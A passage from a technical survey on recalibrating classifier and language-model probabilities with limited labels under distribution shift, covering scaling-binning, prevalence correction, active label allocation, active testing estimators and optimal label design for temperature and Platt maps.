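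A map with $d$ parameters fitted by least squares has noise of about $dv/n$. Histogram binning follows the same formula with $d=B$, but its number of parameters has to grow with the sample to reduce misfit. A temperature or Platt map keeps the same one or two parameters, so

$$R\approx m^2+\frac{dv}{n},$$

where $m$ is the RMS misfit of the best map in the family. The part of the RMS error due to noise halves with four times the labels, but the total never falls below $m$.

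As an example, let the true frequency rise evenly from 0.5 for the lowest-scored cases to 1 for the highest, so that $K=0.5$ and the average label variance is $1/6$. The formulas then give these RMS errors:

| Random labels | Best number of bins | Histogram binning | Two parameters, no misfit | Two parameters, misfit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2 | 0.125 | 0.102 | 0.114 |
| 256 | 4 | 0.063 | 0.036 | 0.062 |
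| 2,048 | 8 | 0.031 | 0.013 | 0.052 |

The two-parameter map is better than binning up to about 280 labels when the misfit is 0.05, and up to about 6,500 labels when it is 0.02. Beyond those counts, binning is better.

The rates also let us express the gain from an acquisition rule as a number of labels. If labels chosen by the rule lower the RMS error by 10% at the same label budget, and noise is the only error, random sampling would need $1/0.9^2=1.23$ times as many labels to match them with a two-parameter map, and $1/0.9^3=1.37$ times as many with histogram binning. Once misfit causes most of the error, choosing better labels can't help much unless the team also changes the map.

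### Scaling-binning

Kumar and colleagues combine the two kinds of map in a method called scaling-binning. They wanted the low noise of Platt scaling, but also a finite set of output probabilities, because finite bins can't reveal the full calibration error of a map with continuous outputs. The method has three steps, each of which uses a separate part of the data:

1. Fit a map $g$ with few parameters, such as a Platt map, by minimising squared error on labelled cases.
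2. Apply $g$ to a second set of cases and choose $B$ bins that hold equal numbers of its outputs.
3. Apply $g$ to a third set and average its outputs in each bin. This average becomes the probability for every case in the bin.

Histogram binning would average the labels in the third step, which is much noisier than averaging the outputs of $g$. In a bin that covers probabilities from 0.78 to 0.82 and holds 20 cases, the labels are zeros and ones with a standard deviation of about 0.4, so their average has a standard error of 0.09. The outputs of $g$ all lie within a range of 0.04, and the standard error of their average is below 0.003.

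To reach an RMS calibration error of $\epsilon$, histogram binning needs on the order of $B/\epsilon^2$ samples, while scaling-binning needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2+B$. With 20 bins and an error of 0.05, that is 8,000 samples for histogram binning and 420 for scaling-binning, ignoring constants and logarithms. Kumar and colleagues count labelled samples for every step, but the second and third steps of scaling-binning use only the scores. A team with a large unlabelled pool could run those two steps on the pool and use all its labels for the first.

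The saving depends on the fitted family containing a good map. The guarantee is

$$\mathrm{CE}_2(\hat g_B)^2\le 2\min_{g}\mathrm{CE}_2(g)^2+\epsilon^2 ,$$

where $\mathrm{CE}_2$ is the RMS calibration error, $\hat g_B$ is the final binned map and the minimum is over the maps available in the first step. If the best Platt map has an error of 0.05, the guarantee can't fall below about 0.07, even with unlimited labels.

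Kumar and colleagues compared scaling-binning with histogram binning on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They drew 1,000 images for recalibration, adjusted each class separately with 100 bins, and repeated the procedure 100 times. Scaling-binning had a 35% lower calibration error. This setting disadvantages histogram binning, because 100 bins leave only ten labels in each, whereas the $n^{1/3}$ rule gives about ten bins. In a fairer comparison, where both methods had to keep the calibration error below 0.02, scaling-binning could use more bins and had a 9% lower Brier score. In separate simulations with a fixed number of bins, the squared calibration error of both methods halved when the number of labels doubled, consistent with the theory. None of these experiments involved a distribution shift.

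Checking a fitted calibration map can take more labels than fitting it. To estimate a squared calibration error of $\mathcal{E}^2$ to within half its value, the usual binned estimate needs on the order of $B/\mathcal{E}^2$ labels, where $B$ is the number of bins, and the bias-corrected version needs on the order of $\sqrt B/\mathcal{E}^2$. Ignoring constants, for 20 bins and a calibration error of 0.05, the bias-corrected version needs about 1,800 labels, compared with about 400 for fitting the map.

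### Reusing a source map under label shift

Under label shift, Bayes' rule converts calibrated source probabilities into target ones once the new class frequencies are known, so a team doesn't have to relearn the whole calibration map. Sun and colleagues fit the source map by histogram binning on plentiful source labels, then use the target labels only to estimate the new class frequencies. With two classes, they need to estimate only one number from the target labels, the new prevalence.

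Suppose prevalence falls from 50% to 10%. A case with a source probability of 0.9 then has a target probability of 0.5. With 100 random target labels, the estimated prevalence has a standard error of three percentage points. If the estimate is 13% instead of 10%, the corrected probability is 0.57.

With enough source labels, the squared error falls as $1/n_t$, where $n_t$ is the number of target labels. If the target labels are binned from scratch, it falls as $n_t^{-2/3}$. Reaching an RMS error of 0.05 takes on the order of 400 target labels with the first method and 8,000 with the second. The bound for the first method also includes the error of the source map, multiplied by a factor that grows quickly with the shift. The factor is about 290 for a fall from 50% to 10%, but this is a worst case, and the method did far better in simulation.

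The simulation used this fall in prevalence, with 1,000 source labels and 100 target labels. The table splits the squared error into miscalibration and lost sharpness.

| Map | Miscalibration | Lost sharpness | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source binning, unchanged | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.019 |
| Prevalence correction of the raw scores | 0.026 | 0 | 0.026 |
| Target binning from scratch | 0.002 | 0.049 | 0.051 |
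| Source binning, then prevalence correction | 0.0002 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

Binning from scratch produced fairly well-calibrated probabilities but had the largest total error. With 100 labels, the $n^{1/3}$ rule gives only four or five bins. When 10% of cases are positive, bins that wide mix most of the positives with many negatives.

The simulation does not include Platt scaling fitted on the target labels, which a team would probably try first. Sun and colleagues drew the inputs of both classes from normal distributions with equal variance, and with their choice of scores the true map is exactly a Platt map, with slope 4 and an intercept set by the prevalence. Platt scaling on the 100 target labels would therefore have had no misfit, and its error would also have fallen as $1/n_t$. The result shows a large advantage over binning from scratch, but not over a two-parameter map fitted on the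 target.

The target labels may not be necessary. Sun and colleagues point out that existing methods for estimating prevalence from unlabelled target inputs reach the same $1/n_t$ rate, where $n_t$ now counts unlabelled cases. If the team is sure that only the class frequencies have changed, it can save its labels, which are more useful for checking that assumption.

### Typed decision models under prevalence shift

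A larger experiment supports the two-stage approach on real models, though with artificial shifts. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) studied models that return probabilities over a user-supplied list of options and generate no text. They tested the commercial model Jev and two open ones, Tev1-4B and Nimble-9B, along with the language models underlying the open ones and two classifiers trained on each task. The tasks were classifying requests to digital assistants (in two datasets, CLINC150 with 150 classes and HWU64 with 64), financial sentiment, hate speech and question types.

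Iqbal and colleagues created each shift by drawing new class frequencies at random and resampling the test cases of each class to match. They fitted the recalibration maps on unshifted development sets of 498 to 2,994 labelled cases, and no correction used target labels. The table gives the average ECE over 200 moderate shifts. "EM" re-estimates the class frequencies from the unlabelled target cases, and "recalibration + EM" first fits a temperature and a constant for each class on the development set. The last column shows the result of adjusting the raw probabilities with the true target frequencies.

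| Model and task | Raw | EM | Temperature | Recalibration + EM | True frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, financial sentiment | 0.107 | 0.089 | 0.054 | 0.038 | 0.063 |
| Jev, hate speech | 0.271 | 0.254 | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.183 |
| Jev, question types | 0.059 | 0.049 | 0.059 | 0.037 | 0.046 |
| Nimble-9B, financial sentiment | 0.271 | 0.243 | 0.132 | 0.035 | 0.101 |
| Trained DeBERTa classifier, hate speech | 0.140 | 0.116 | 0.066 | 0.037 | 0.097 |

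In every row, recalibrating and then applying EM did better than adjusting uncalibrated probabilities with the true target frequencies. Most of the error was present before the shift, and recalibrating on source labels removed much of it. There was less error to remove on the two assistant tasks, where Jev's raw error was below 0.05.

Jev and the other untrained models have no known class frequencies to start EM from, so Iqbal and colleagues used each model's average prediction on the development set. Starting from the true source frequencies increased the error. Jev's error on financial sentiment rose from 0.107 to 0.172, because EM then treated the model's bias towards certain classes as a change in the population.

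The test setup favours prevalence correction, because resampling within classes guarantees that the label-shift assumption holds. EM did harm on the real domain changes that Afrin and Shihab tested. Small differences in the table mean little, since resampling alone raised the measured ECE by up to 1.4 percentage points when there was no shift.

### What happens when the labels train the model

Iqbal and colleagues also used sets of 100 to 5,000 labels to train the classifiers themselves, and tested them on unshifted data. The table gives the ECE of DeBERTa, a mid-sized language model with a new output layer for each task, calculated by adding Jev's ECE to the reported differences.

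| Training labels | Financial sentiment | Question types | Hate speech | HWU64 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.262 | 0.109 | 0.393 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| 250 | 0.194 | 0.058 | 0.298 | 0.162 | 0.155 |
| 500 | 0.159 | 0.060 | 0.346 | 0.165 | 0.321 |
| 1,000 | 0.143 | 0.029 | 0.254 | 0.310 | 0.395 |
| 2,500 | 0.117 | 0.021 | 0.178 | 0.139 | 0.503 |
| 5,000 | – | – | 0.164 | 0.035 | 0.035 |

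Calibration mostly improved with more labels on the three tasks with few classes, but on the other two it became much worse before it improved. With 100 labels on CLINC150, the classifier's ECE was low because its accuracy and confidence were both low. With 2,500 labels, it was right 82% of the time, but its average confidence was 32%.

Iqbal and colleagues think that their fixed training schedule, which made 20 passes through the data for up to 500 labels and five for more, probably stopped too early when there were many classes. A larger language model they fine-tuned on the same schedule did not have this problem. Its ECE on CLINC150 fell from 0.044 with 100 labels to 0.015 with 2,500, probably because it could already read the options and did not have to learn every class from a few examples. The smooth rates for recalibration maps do not carry over to retraining, where the training procedure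 can matter more than the number of labels.

The stated budgets also leave out some of the labels. At every budget, Iqbal and colleagues used the whole development set to choose the learning rate and which saved version of the model to keep. The 100-label classifier for financial sentiment therefore relied on another 775 labels. Iqbal and colleagues also matched the class proportions of each training subset to those of the full training set, which a team buying labels at random can't do because it doesn't know the classes in advance.

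They later repeated the experiment with a fifth of each budget reserved for these choices. With 100 labels, DeBERTa's Macro-F1, a measure of classification quality that counts every class equally, fell from 64.3 to 51.0 on financial sentiment. On CLINC150, all five training runs with 100 labels failed, but with 1,000 labels the score rose from 51.5 to 77.4. The rerun also changed the training schedule, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the extra labels. Because its results are for Macro-F1, they don't show how much the extra labels had improved calibration.

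### Choosing a map for the budget

These three papers do not compare maps across a range of target budgets under real shift, so the choice of map depends partly on the rates. With tens of labels, temperature scaling is safest because noise dominates and it has only one parameter. Afrin and Shihab's result with 16 labels supports this under real changes of domain, at least for small language-model judges. If label shift is credible and a good source map exists, correcting that map for the new prevalence also requires only one number, but the evidence for this comes from simulated shifts.

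With hundreds of labels, the noise is usually low enough for Platt scaling. For a task with a few classes, a temperature plus one constant per class is also reasonable. Iqbal and colleagues fitted such maps on 498 to 1,921 labels for tasks with three to six classes and got good results, although these were source labels. Histogram binning becomes competitive in this range only if the simpler map fits badly.

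With thousands of labels, the team can fit flexible maps, but these are not necessarily better than simple ones. On unshifted CIFAR-100 data, Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling with a single temperature beat histogram binning even with 5,000 labels, as expected from the rates when the simple map's misfit is small. With this many labels, the team can test for misfit by fitting both maps on most of the labels and comparing their Brier scores on the rest. If the simple map fits well but the team needs a finite set of probabilities that it can check, scaling-binning is the better choice, and Kumar and colleagues' test with 1,000 labels supports it on unshifted data. If the simple map fits badly, scaling-binning will too, and histogram binning with a number of bins that grows as $n^{1/3}$ is better.

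## Choosing labels to measure miscalibration

If a team chooses cases to label at random, each score bin gets labels in proportion to its number of cases, so most labels go to bins where the model is confident and usually right. Nearly all of those labels have the same value, so each adds little information. Since the team can see every score before buying labels, it can instead choose how many to buy for each bin.

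### Dividing a budget among score bins

Let $p_b$ be the share of the pool in bin $b$, and let $\theta_b$ be the model's accuracy in that bin. We can compute each bin's share and mean confidence from the unlabelled pool, so only $\theta_b$ is unknown. If we label $n_b$ cases drawn at random from the bin, the observed accuracy has variance $\theta_b(1-\theta_b)/n_b$.

Suppose first that the team wants to know the accuracy of every bin, with errors in large bins counting for more. It then has to minimise

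$$\sum_b \frac{p_b\,\theta_b(1-\theta_b)}{n_b}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_b n_b=n .$$

One more label in bin $b$ lowers its term by about $p_b\theta_b(1-\theta_b)/n_b^2$. If this saving were larger in one bin than in another, moving a label there would lower the total. At the best division all the savings are therefore equal, which gives

$$n_b\propto\sqrt{p_b\,\theta_b(1-\theta_b)} .$$

If a team wants to estimate only the overall accuracy, $\sum_b p_b\theta_b$, each bin's variance is multiplied by $p_b^2$ instead of $p_b$. The best division of labels is then $n_b\propto p_b\sqrt{\theta_b(1-\theta_b)}$, known as Neyman allocation, which gives large bins more labels than the first rule does.

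In the three-band example, 100 labels divide as follows. The last column gives how many randomly chosen labels would be needed for the same precision on the stated goal.

| Goal | High band | Middle band | Low band | Equivalent random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each band | 34 | 36 | 30 | 170 |
| Overall accuracy | 53 | 30 | 17 | 115 |
| Random choice | 70 | 20 | 10 | 100 |

The gain for overall accuracy is small partly because the random-label estimate in the comparison also uses the known band sizes. A plain average of random labels, which ignores the bands, would need about 140 labels.

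The second rule is usually better for ECE. If the labels show clearly that a bin is overconfident, its gap $|\theta_b-s_b|$ is $s_b-\theta_b$, where $s_b$ is the mean confidence. ECE is then a sum of bin accuracies weighted by $p_b$, plus or minus known constants, so its variance has the same form as that of overall accuracy. If the 100 labels were allocated by the first rule, they would estimate ECE only about as precisely as 98 random ones, because that rule takes too many labels away from the high band.

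### Active Bayesian assessment

Both rules require the accuracies that the team is trying to find. Ji, Logan and colleagues (2020), in *Active Bayesian Assessment of Black-Box Classifiers*, start from a guess based on the model's own scores and revise it after every label. They describe each bin's accuracy by a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for an unknown proportion. The starting distribution is $\mathrm{Beta}(2s_b,\,2(1-s_b))$, which has the same weight as two imaginary labels with accuracy $s_b$. After $r$ correct predictions in $n_b$ real labels, the estimated accuracy is

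$$\hat\theta_b=\frac{2s_b+r}{2+n_b} .$$

The method chooses each label by Thompson sampling, which acts on a random draw from the current beliefs instead of on the best current estimate:

1. Draw one plausible accuracy for each bin from its Beta distribution.
2. Calculate how much one more label in each bin would reduce $p_b$ times the variance of its accuracy, if the drawn value were true.
3. Label a random case from the bin with the largest expected reduction.
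4. Update that bin's distribution and repeat.

The prior strongly affects the estimate when labels are few. Suppose the model's first five labeled predictions in the high band, where mean confidence is 0.97, are all correct. A flat prior, which treats every accuracy as equally likely, gives an estimate of $6/7=0.86$ and makes the model look overconfident by 0.11. The prior based on the scores gives 0.99, closer to the true accuracy of 0.95.

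Ji and colleagues compared random labels with a flat prior, random labels with the informed prior, and active selection with the informed prior. They used ten equal-width score bins and averaged over 1,000 runs. The table shows their results at 100 labels, with image classifiers in the first three rows and text classifiers in the rest. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, 20 Newsgroups contains messages from discussion groups, and DBpedia contains text about 14 kinds of subject.

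| Data | ECE error: flat, random | ECE error: informed, random | ECE error: informed, active | Bin accuracy error: flat, random | Bin accuracy error: informed, random | Bin accuracy error: informed, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 25.7% | 21.5% | 23.2% | 11.0 | 9.3 | 8.1 |
| ImageNet | 66.0% | 40.8% | 22.1% | 11.1 | 8.8 | 7.1 |
| SVHN | 108.2% | 80.6% | 36.6% | 4.4 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
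| 20 Newsgroups | 24.7% | 22.3% | 28.7% | 8.9 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| DBpedia | 169.1% | 125.9% | 60.9% | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 |

The ECE columns give the average estimation error as a percentage of the ECE on the full test set. The other columns give the RMS error of the bin accuracies, in percentage points.

On SVHN, the informed prior reduced the error in the ECE estimate from 108% to 81% without changing which cases were labelled. Active selection then reduced it to 37%. On ImageNet, SVHN and DBpedia, 20 actively selected labels gave a lower error than 100 random labels with the same prior. These gains are large, but the random baselines on SVHN and DBpedia were very weak. Reporting an ECE of zero without using any labels would give an error of 100%, which is lower than three of the four random results on those two datasets.

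On CIFAR-100 and 20 Newsgroups, active selection estimated ECE less accurately than random labels with the same prior at every budget tested. On 20 Newsgroups with 100 labels, it was even less accurate than random labels with a flat prior. But it improved the estimates of bin accuracy on both datasets. The results probably differ because the method minimises the error in bin accuracy, the first goal above, which requires a different division of labels than estimating ECE. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop a rule aimed directly at ECE.

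Active selection helped more consistently when the task was to find the predicted class with the worst calibration. The method samples a plausible ECE for each class and labels a case from the class with the highest sampled value. On CIFAR-100, it needed 43% of the test labels to identify the worst class, compared with 88% for random selection. On ImageNet, it needed 31%, compared with 90%. Active selection still needed thousands of labels, because each class has its own set of bins.

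All of these experiments tested each model on the standard test set for its training data. Ji and colleagues leave label shift and covariate shift to future work, so their results do not measure how well the informed prior works when shift has made the scores misleading.

### Misleading early labels and misleading scores

A simpler method would put the current estimates of $\theta_b$ into the allocation formula. In the three-band example, the model is right on all of the first five labeled examples in the high band with probability $0.95^5=0.77$. If that happens, the estimated variance there is zero and the method never labels the band again. The team would then conclude that the model is always right on 70% of the pool and slightly underconfident there, when it is overconfident. Thompson sampling avoids this because the accuracy is still uncertain after a few labels, so some draws give the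 band a large variance.

Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, apply the same idea to any quantity that has an average, such as the Brier score. They prove that the division of labels converges to the Neyman allocation and that having to learn the variances adds nothing to the error in the long run. They tested the method on CivilComments, a collection of online comments, divided into five equal groups by the model's confidence. Its mean squared error was 7% to 14% lower than when labels were divided equally among the groups, and it came within about 8% of the best possible allocation. With few initial labels, the error of rules that relied on the early estimates could grow more than tenfold. Yu, Zhai and Sra (2019), in *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling*, also learn the variances during labelling, and they prove that no method can improve on theirs by more than logarithmic factors.

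The modest gain on CivilComments is consistent with the three-band example, where Neyman allocation lowers the squared error by 13% compared with allocating labels in proportion to band size. Morikawa and colleagues also cover labels with different prices. For a yes-or-no outcome, if a label from group $b$ costs $c_b$, the number of labels from that group should be proportional to $p_b\sqrt{\theta_b(1-\theta_b)}/\sqrt{c_b}$. A group whose labels cost four times as much therefore gets half as many, other things being equal.

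This gain can be lost under shift if the team uses the model's scores to fix the allocation in advance. In the three-band example, treating the confidences as accuracies gives a division of 50, 30 and 20, which adds less than 1% to the variance. But if accuracy in the high band fell to 0.70 while confidence stayed at 0.97, the same division would have a 17% higher variance than one in proportion to band size. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) recommends proportional allocation by default, and Neyman allocation only when the predictions of the model's performance are well calibrated. After a shift nobody knows whether they are, so a team should either start with a proportional sample or keep updating the allocation as labels arrive.

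### Weighting individually chosen cases

When a rule selects only the bin and cases are drawn at random within it, weighting each bin by its share of the pool is enough to correct the overall average. Many acquisition rules instead select individual cases, such as those the model is least certain about. These cases tend to be harder than others in the same bin, so their average loss overstates the average loss in the pool, and weighting by bin share cannot correct the error.

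The remedy is to choose cases at random but with unequal, known probabilities, and to give a case that was unlikely to be chosen more weight. Let the pool have $N$ cases with losses $L_1,\dots,L_N$, and let $q_m(i)$ be the probability that the rule picks case $i$ as its $m$-th label. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, build their correction from the quantity

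$$a_m=\frac1N\left(\sum_{t<m}L_{i_t}+\frac{L_{i_m}}{q_m(i_m)}\right),$$

where $i_t$ is the case labelled at step $t$. The sum is the known loss of the cases already labelled. The second term estimates the total loss of the rest, because its expected value is $\sum_i q_m(i)\,L_i/q_m(i)=\sum_i L_i$ over the unlabelled cases. Each $a_m$ is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average loss in the pool. Using only the second term would leave out the labelled cases, which the rule can no longer pick, and the estimate would be biased.

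A plain average of $a_1,\dots,a_M$ is unbiased as well, but it counts early labels more heavily because they reappear in every later term. The levelled unbiased risk estimator removes this imbalance:

$$\hat R=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}v_mL_{i_m},\qquad v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\,(u_m-1).$$

Here $u_m$ is the probability of choosing case $i_m$ by uniform sampling from the unlabelled cases, divided by the probability $q_m(i_m)$ that the rule gave it. If the rule picks every unlabelled case with the same probability, or the team labels the whole pool, all the weights equal 1 and the formula reduces to the ordinary average. With a pool of 1,000 and a budget of 100, the first case chosen has a weight of 0.55 if the rule made it twice as likely to be chosen as under uniform sampling, and 4.6 if the rule made it a fifth as likely.

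Every unlabelled case must have some chance of being chosen. If a rule always picks the case with the lowest confidence, the others have zero probability of being chosen, and no weighting can account for their losses. Farquhar and colleagues suggest turning a ranking like this into selection probabilities, or choosing uniformly at random in a fixed fraction of steps.

The estimator is unbiased under any shift, as long as the pool comes from the target distribution. The shift can still make it very imprecise, because its variance depends on how well the rule predicts which cases have high losses.

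### Active testing

In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) use the levelled estimator to measure a fixed model's average loss with few labels. Ideally, the probability of choosing a case is proportional to its loss, $q(i)=L_i/\sum_jL_j$. The estimate after one label is then $L_i/(Nq(i))=\sum_jL_j/N$, which is the exact average loss whichever case is chosen. Since the losses are unknown, Kossen and colleagues train a second model, the surrogate, and sample in proportion to the loss it predicts.

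For the Brier score, if the surrogate gives a probability $\pi$ that a prediction with score $S$ is correct, the predicted loss is

$$(S-\pi)^2+\pi(1-\pi).$$

The first term is large when the surrogate's probability $\pi$ is far from the score $S$, and the second is large when the outcome is uncertain. If the team uses the original model as the surrogate, then $\pi=S$ and the first term vanishes, so the rule can't favor miscalibrated cases. For a case with a score of 0.97, the predicted loss would be 0.03. If the true probability were 0.70, the expected loss would be 0.28, and the rule would choose such cases far too rarely.

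The experiments support this. On a network trained on only 250 images of clothing, sampling by the model's own uncertainty was less precise than random sampling. Surrogates that made different mistakes, including a group of separately trained networks and a much simpler random forest, did better. With full-sized training sets and groups of networks as surrogates, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on the clothing images and on CIFAR-10, and about half as many on CIFAR-100. When Kossen and colleagues left out the weights, the estimates clearly overstated the loss. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so these savings, too, were measured on unshifted data.

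*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) makes active testing practical for large models by reducing the computation it needs. The surrogate is a language model whose prompt contains a few randomly chosen labelled examples. It then stays fixed, and it can be much smaller than the model under test. With Llama-2 models of 7 and 70 billion parameters on four text-classification tasks, active testing lowered the median squared error of the estimated log loss by 32% across tasks, models and budgets of up to 400 labels. Random sampling would need roughly 1.5 times as many labels for the same error. The reduction was usually between 25% and 50%, and reached 80% in some settings.

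The weights are sensitive to bad labels. On a set of film-review sentences, a 70-billion-parameter surrogate did poorly at evaluating a model of the same size. Berrada and colleagues found that 75% of the 45 sentences on which the tested model had the highest log loss were mislabeled. Removing the high-loss sentences solved the problem. A good surrogate predicts that the model will be right on such sentences and seldom chooses them, so any that are chosen have both a huge loss and a large weight. The 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked on the same data, probably because its predictions were less confident.

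A team that runs active testing once also needs to know how far off its estimate may be. Berrada and colleagues estimated this error by resampling the weighted losses. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time, rising to about 94% in most runs after 100 labels. The method has no theoretical guarantee because it ignores the dependence between successive choices. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) provides intervals that are valid for large samples. It also reduces the variance by using a strong model's predictions to estimate each loss, so the levelled estimator only has to correct the difference between the predicted and true losses.

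The method has been hard to extend to models that write out their answers. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted the levelled estimator for these models in two ways, and neither beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks. They attribute this to the individual weights, which become very large when the surrogate is confident about a question that is hard for the tested model. They instead return to dividing the budget among groups. A smaller model answers each question ten times, and they sort the questions into five groups by how much the answers disagree in meaning, then give more labels to the groups with more disagreement. With 70 labels, this reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with random sampling, and on average it saved 22.9% of the labels.

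Liu and colleagues replace $\sqrt{\theta_b(1-\theta_b)}$ with the smaller model's estimate of it plus a constant of 0.75. Since the square root is never above 0.5, no group can get labels at more than 1.67 times the rate of another. This limits the possible gain, but also the damage when the smaller model is wrong about which questions are hard. The approach is therefore safer than individual weights when a shift may have affected the smaller model too.

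### From average losses to calibration error

Active testing can estimate the Brier score or log loss under shift without bias. In the three-band example, however, miscalibration adds only 0.003 to the Brier score, while an estimate of that score from 100 random labels has a standard error of 0.023. Even half that standard error would be too large to detect the miscalibration. Using the same labels to score the model before and after a perfect correction cancels much of the noise, but the standard error of the difference is still about 0.005.

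ECE itself is not an average of losses. The signed gap in a bin is one, since

$$\Delta_b=p_b(s_b-\theta_b)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{S\in B_b\}(S-Y)\big],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 for cases in the bin and 0 for the rest. The levelled weights therefore give an unbiased estimate $\hat\Delta_b$. ECE adds up the absolute values of these gaps, and $\mathbb{E}|\hat\Delta_b|\ge|\mathbb{E}\hat\Delta_b|=|\Delta_b|$. Weighting therefore leaves ECE with the same upward bias that it has on random labels. In the three-band example, the true ECE is 0.044, but the expected estimate from 100 labels is 0.054 under either allocation rule and 0.055 if the labels are divided 70, 20 and 10. Choosing the labels well does almost nothing about this bias.

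Squaring the gaps makes the bias easier to remove, because $\mathbb{E}[\hat\Delta_b^2]=\Delta_b^2+\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta_b)$ and the variance can be estimated and subtracted. If the team fixes the number of labels for each bin in advance and draws them at random within the bin, the correction for random labels works unchanged. The corrected estimate can be slightly negative in small samples, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes. For the absolute version, Kumar and colleagues subtract an approximation of the bias, which they describe as a heuristic. Roelofs and colleagues reduced the average bias by a further 31% on random samples by using the largest number of equal-sized bins for which accuracy still rose from each bin to the next.

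*V-ECE* (2026) uses the fact that only the sign of each gap causes the difficulty. It fits a recalibration map on separate labels to predict whether the model is overconfident or underconfident at each score. If $\hat\sigma(S)$ is $+1$ for predicted overconfidence and $-1$ otherwise, the average of $\hat\sigma(S)(S-Y)$ estimates the calibration error. This is an ordinary average over cases, so in principle the levelled weights apply to it. The estimate is unbiased when every sign is right, even if the map gets the size of the gaps wrong. A wrong sign lowers the estimate by twice the bin's contribution. In the three-band example, the wrong sign in the high band would lower it from 0.044 to 0.016.

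Another approach gives up unbiasedness and chooses a set of cases that resembles the pool on the quantity of interest. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) does this for the correlation between a language-model judge's scores and human ratings, which, like ECE, is not an average over cases. The method draws 20 random subsets and uses other language models as stand-ins for the human raters. It then collects human ratings for the subset on which the judge's agreement with those models is closest to its agreement with them on the whole pool. Across 15 datasets and four measures of agreement, the average error was 18.7% lower than with a random subset, and the method needed 32.5% fewer ratings. The same procedure could be used with ECE as the measure. It would help only if subsets that misrepresent the judge's agreement with other models also misrepresent its agreement with people,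 which may no longer be true after a shift that affects all the models alike.

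## Choosing labels to fit a correction to the scores

A label that helps measure miscalibration can be nearly useless for correcting it. Estimating ECE requires labels from the whole score range, most of them from the large bins. A temperature or Platt map assumes a form for the correction, so labels at one or two well-chosen scores can determine the whole map. Both maps are logistic regressions on the log-odds $z$, and the theory of experimental design gives the values of $z$ where labels are most informative for fitting them.

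### What one label adds to a temperature

Write the temperature map as $\sigma(az)$, where the slope $a=1/T$ is below 1 for an overconfident model. Suppose that the map has the right shape, so that a prediction with log-odds $z$ is correct with probability $p=\sigma(az)$. The log-likelihood of its label is $Y\log p+(1-Y)\log(1-p)$, and the derivative with respect to $a$ is $z(Y-p)$. The expected square of that derivative is the Fisher information,

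$$I(z)=z^2\,p(1-p).$$

The variance of the fitted slope is roughly one divided by the sum of the information from each label. With more than two classes, $I$ becomes the variance of the model's raw class scores under the calibrated class probabilities.

Changing the slope moves the log-odds of extreme scores the most, which is why the factor $z^2$ appears. But the outcome of an extreme prediction is nearly certain, so $p(1-p)$ is small there. When the slope is near 1, the product $z^2p(1-p)$ is largest where $z\tanh(z/2)=2$, or $|z|\approx 2.4$.

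| Score | $\lvert z\rvert$ | Information about the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 0.73 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.917 | 2.4 | 0.44 |
| 0.982 | 4 | 0.28 |
| 0.993 | 5 | 0.17 |

Uncertainty sampling, a common rule for choosing which training cases to label, picks those with scores closest to 0.5. These labels are the least useful for choosing a temperature, because every temperature leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged.

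In a pool where a third of the cases have $|z|=1$, a third 2.4 and a third 5, a random label carries 0.267 units of information on average, so 100 random labels give the slope a standard error of $1/\sqrt{26.7}=0.19$. If all 100 labels come from $|z|=2.4$, the standard error is $1/\sqrt{43.9}=0.15$, and random sampling would need 164 labels to match it. Uncertainty sampling would take all 100 from $|z|=1$, which gives only as much information as 74 random labels. The slope is the map's only parameter, so its error determines the error in every probability, and the best labels for estimating the slope are also the best for calibration. Taking all 100 labels from $|z|=2.4$ instead of at random reduces the RMS error of the probabilities from 0.030 to 0.024.

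These figures assume a slope near 1, which a shift may well have changed. For a slope of $a$, the best labels are those whose true probability is 0.917, which means $|z|=2.4/a$. A more overconfident model has a smaller $a$, so its best labels are at higher scores. If the model needs a temperature of 2, for example, the best score is 0.992. In the example pool, 100 labels at $|z|=2.4$ would then be worth only 102 random ones, while 100 labels at $|z|=5$ would be worth 175.

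The formula is also a large-sample approximation. In a small sample, every labelled prediction with a score above 0.5 can turn out to be correct, in which case the likelihood keeps rising with the slope and the fitted temperature goes to zero. With a true slope of 1, this happens in 25% of samples of 16 labels at $|z|=2.4$ and in 13% of random samples of the same size. A penalty that pulls the slope towards 1 prevents it. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) adds a penalty of this kind to a three-parameter map for the combined verdicts of several language-model judges.

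### Fitting a slope and an intercept together

Platt scaling, $\sigma(az+b)$, has an intercept as well. The information is now a matrix,

$$M=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\begin{pmatrix}1&z_i\\ z_i&z_i^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top-left entry is largest for cases with $p=0.5$, so labelling these cases gives the most information about the intercept, but none about the temperature. The usual compromise, D-optimality, maximises the determinant of $M$, which makes the joint confidence region for $a$ and $b$ as small as possible. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (Atkinson and Woods, 2015) gives the solution, which puts half of the labels where $az+b=-1.5434$ and half where $az+b=1.5434$, so the true probabilities are 0.176 and 0.824.

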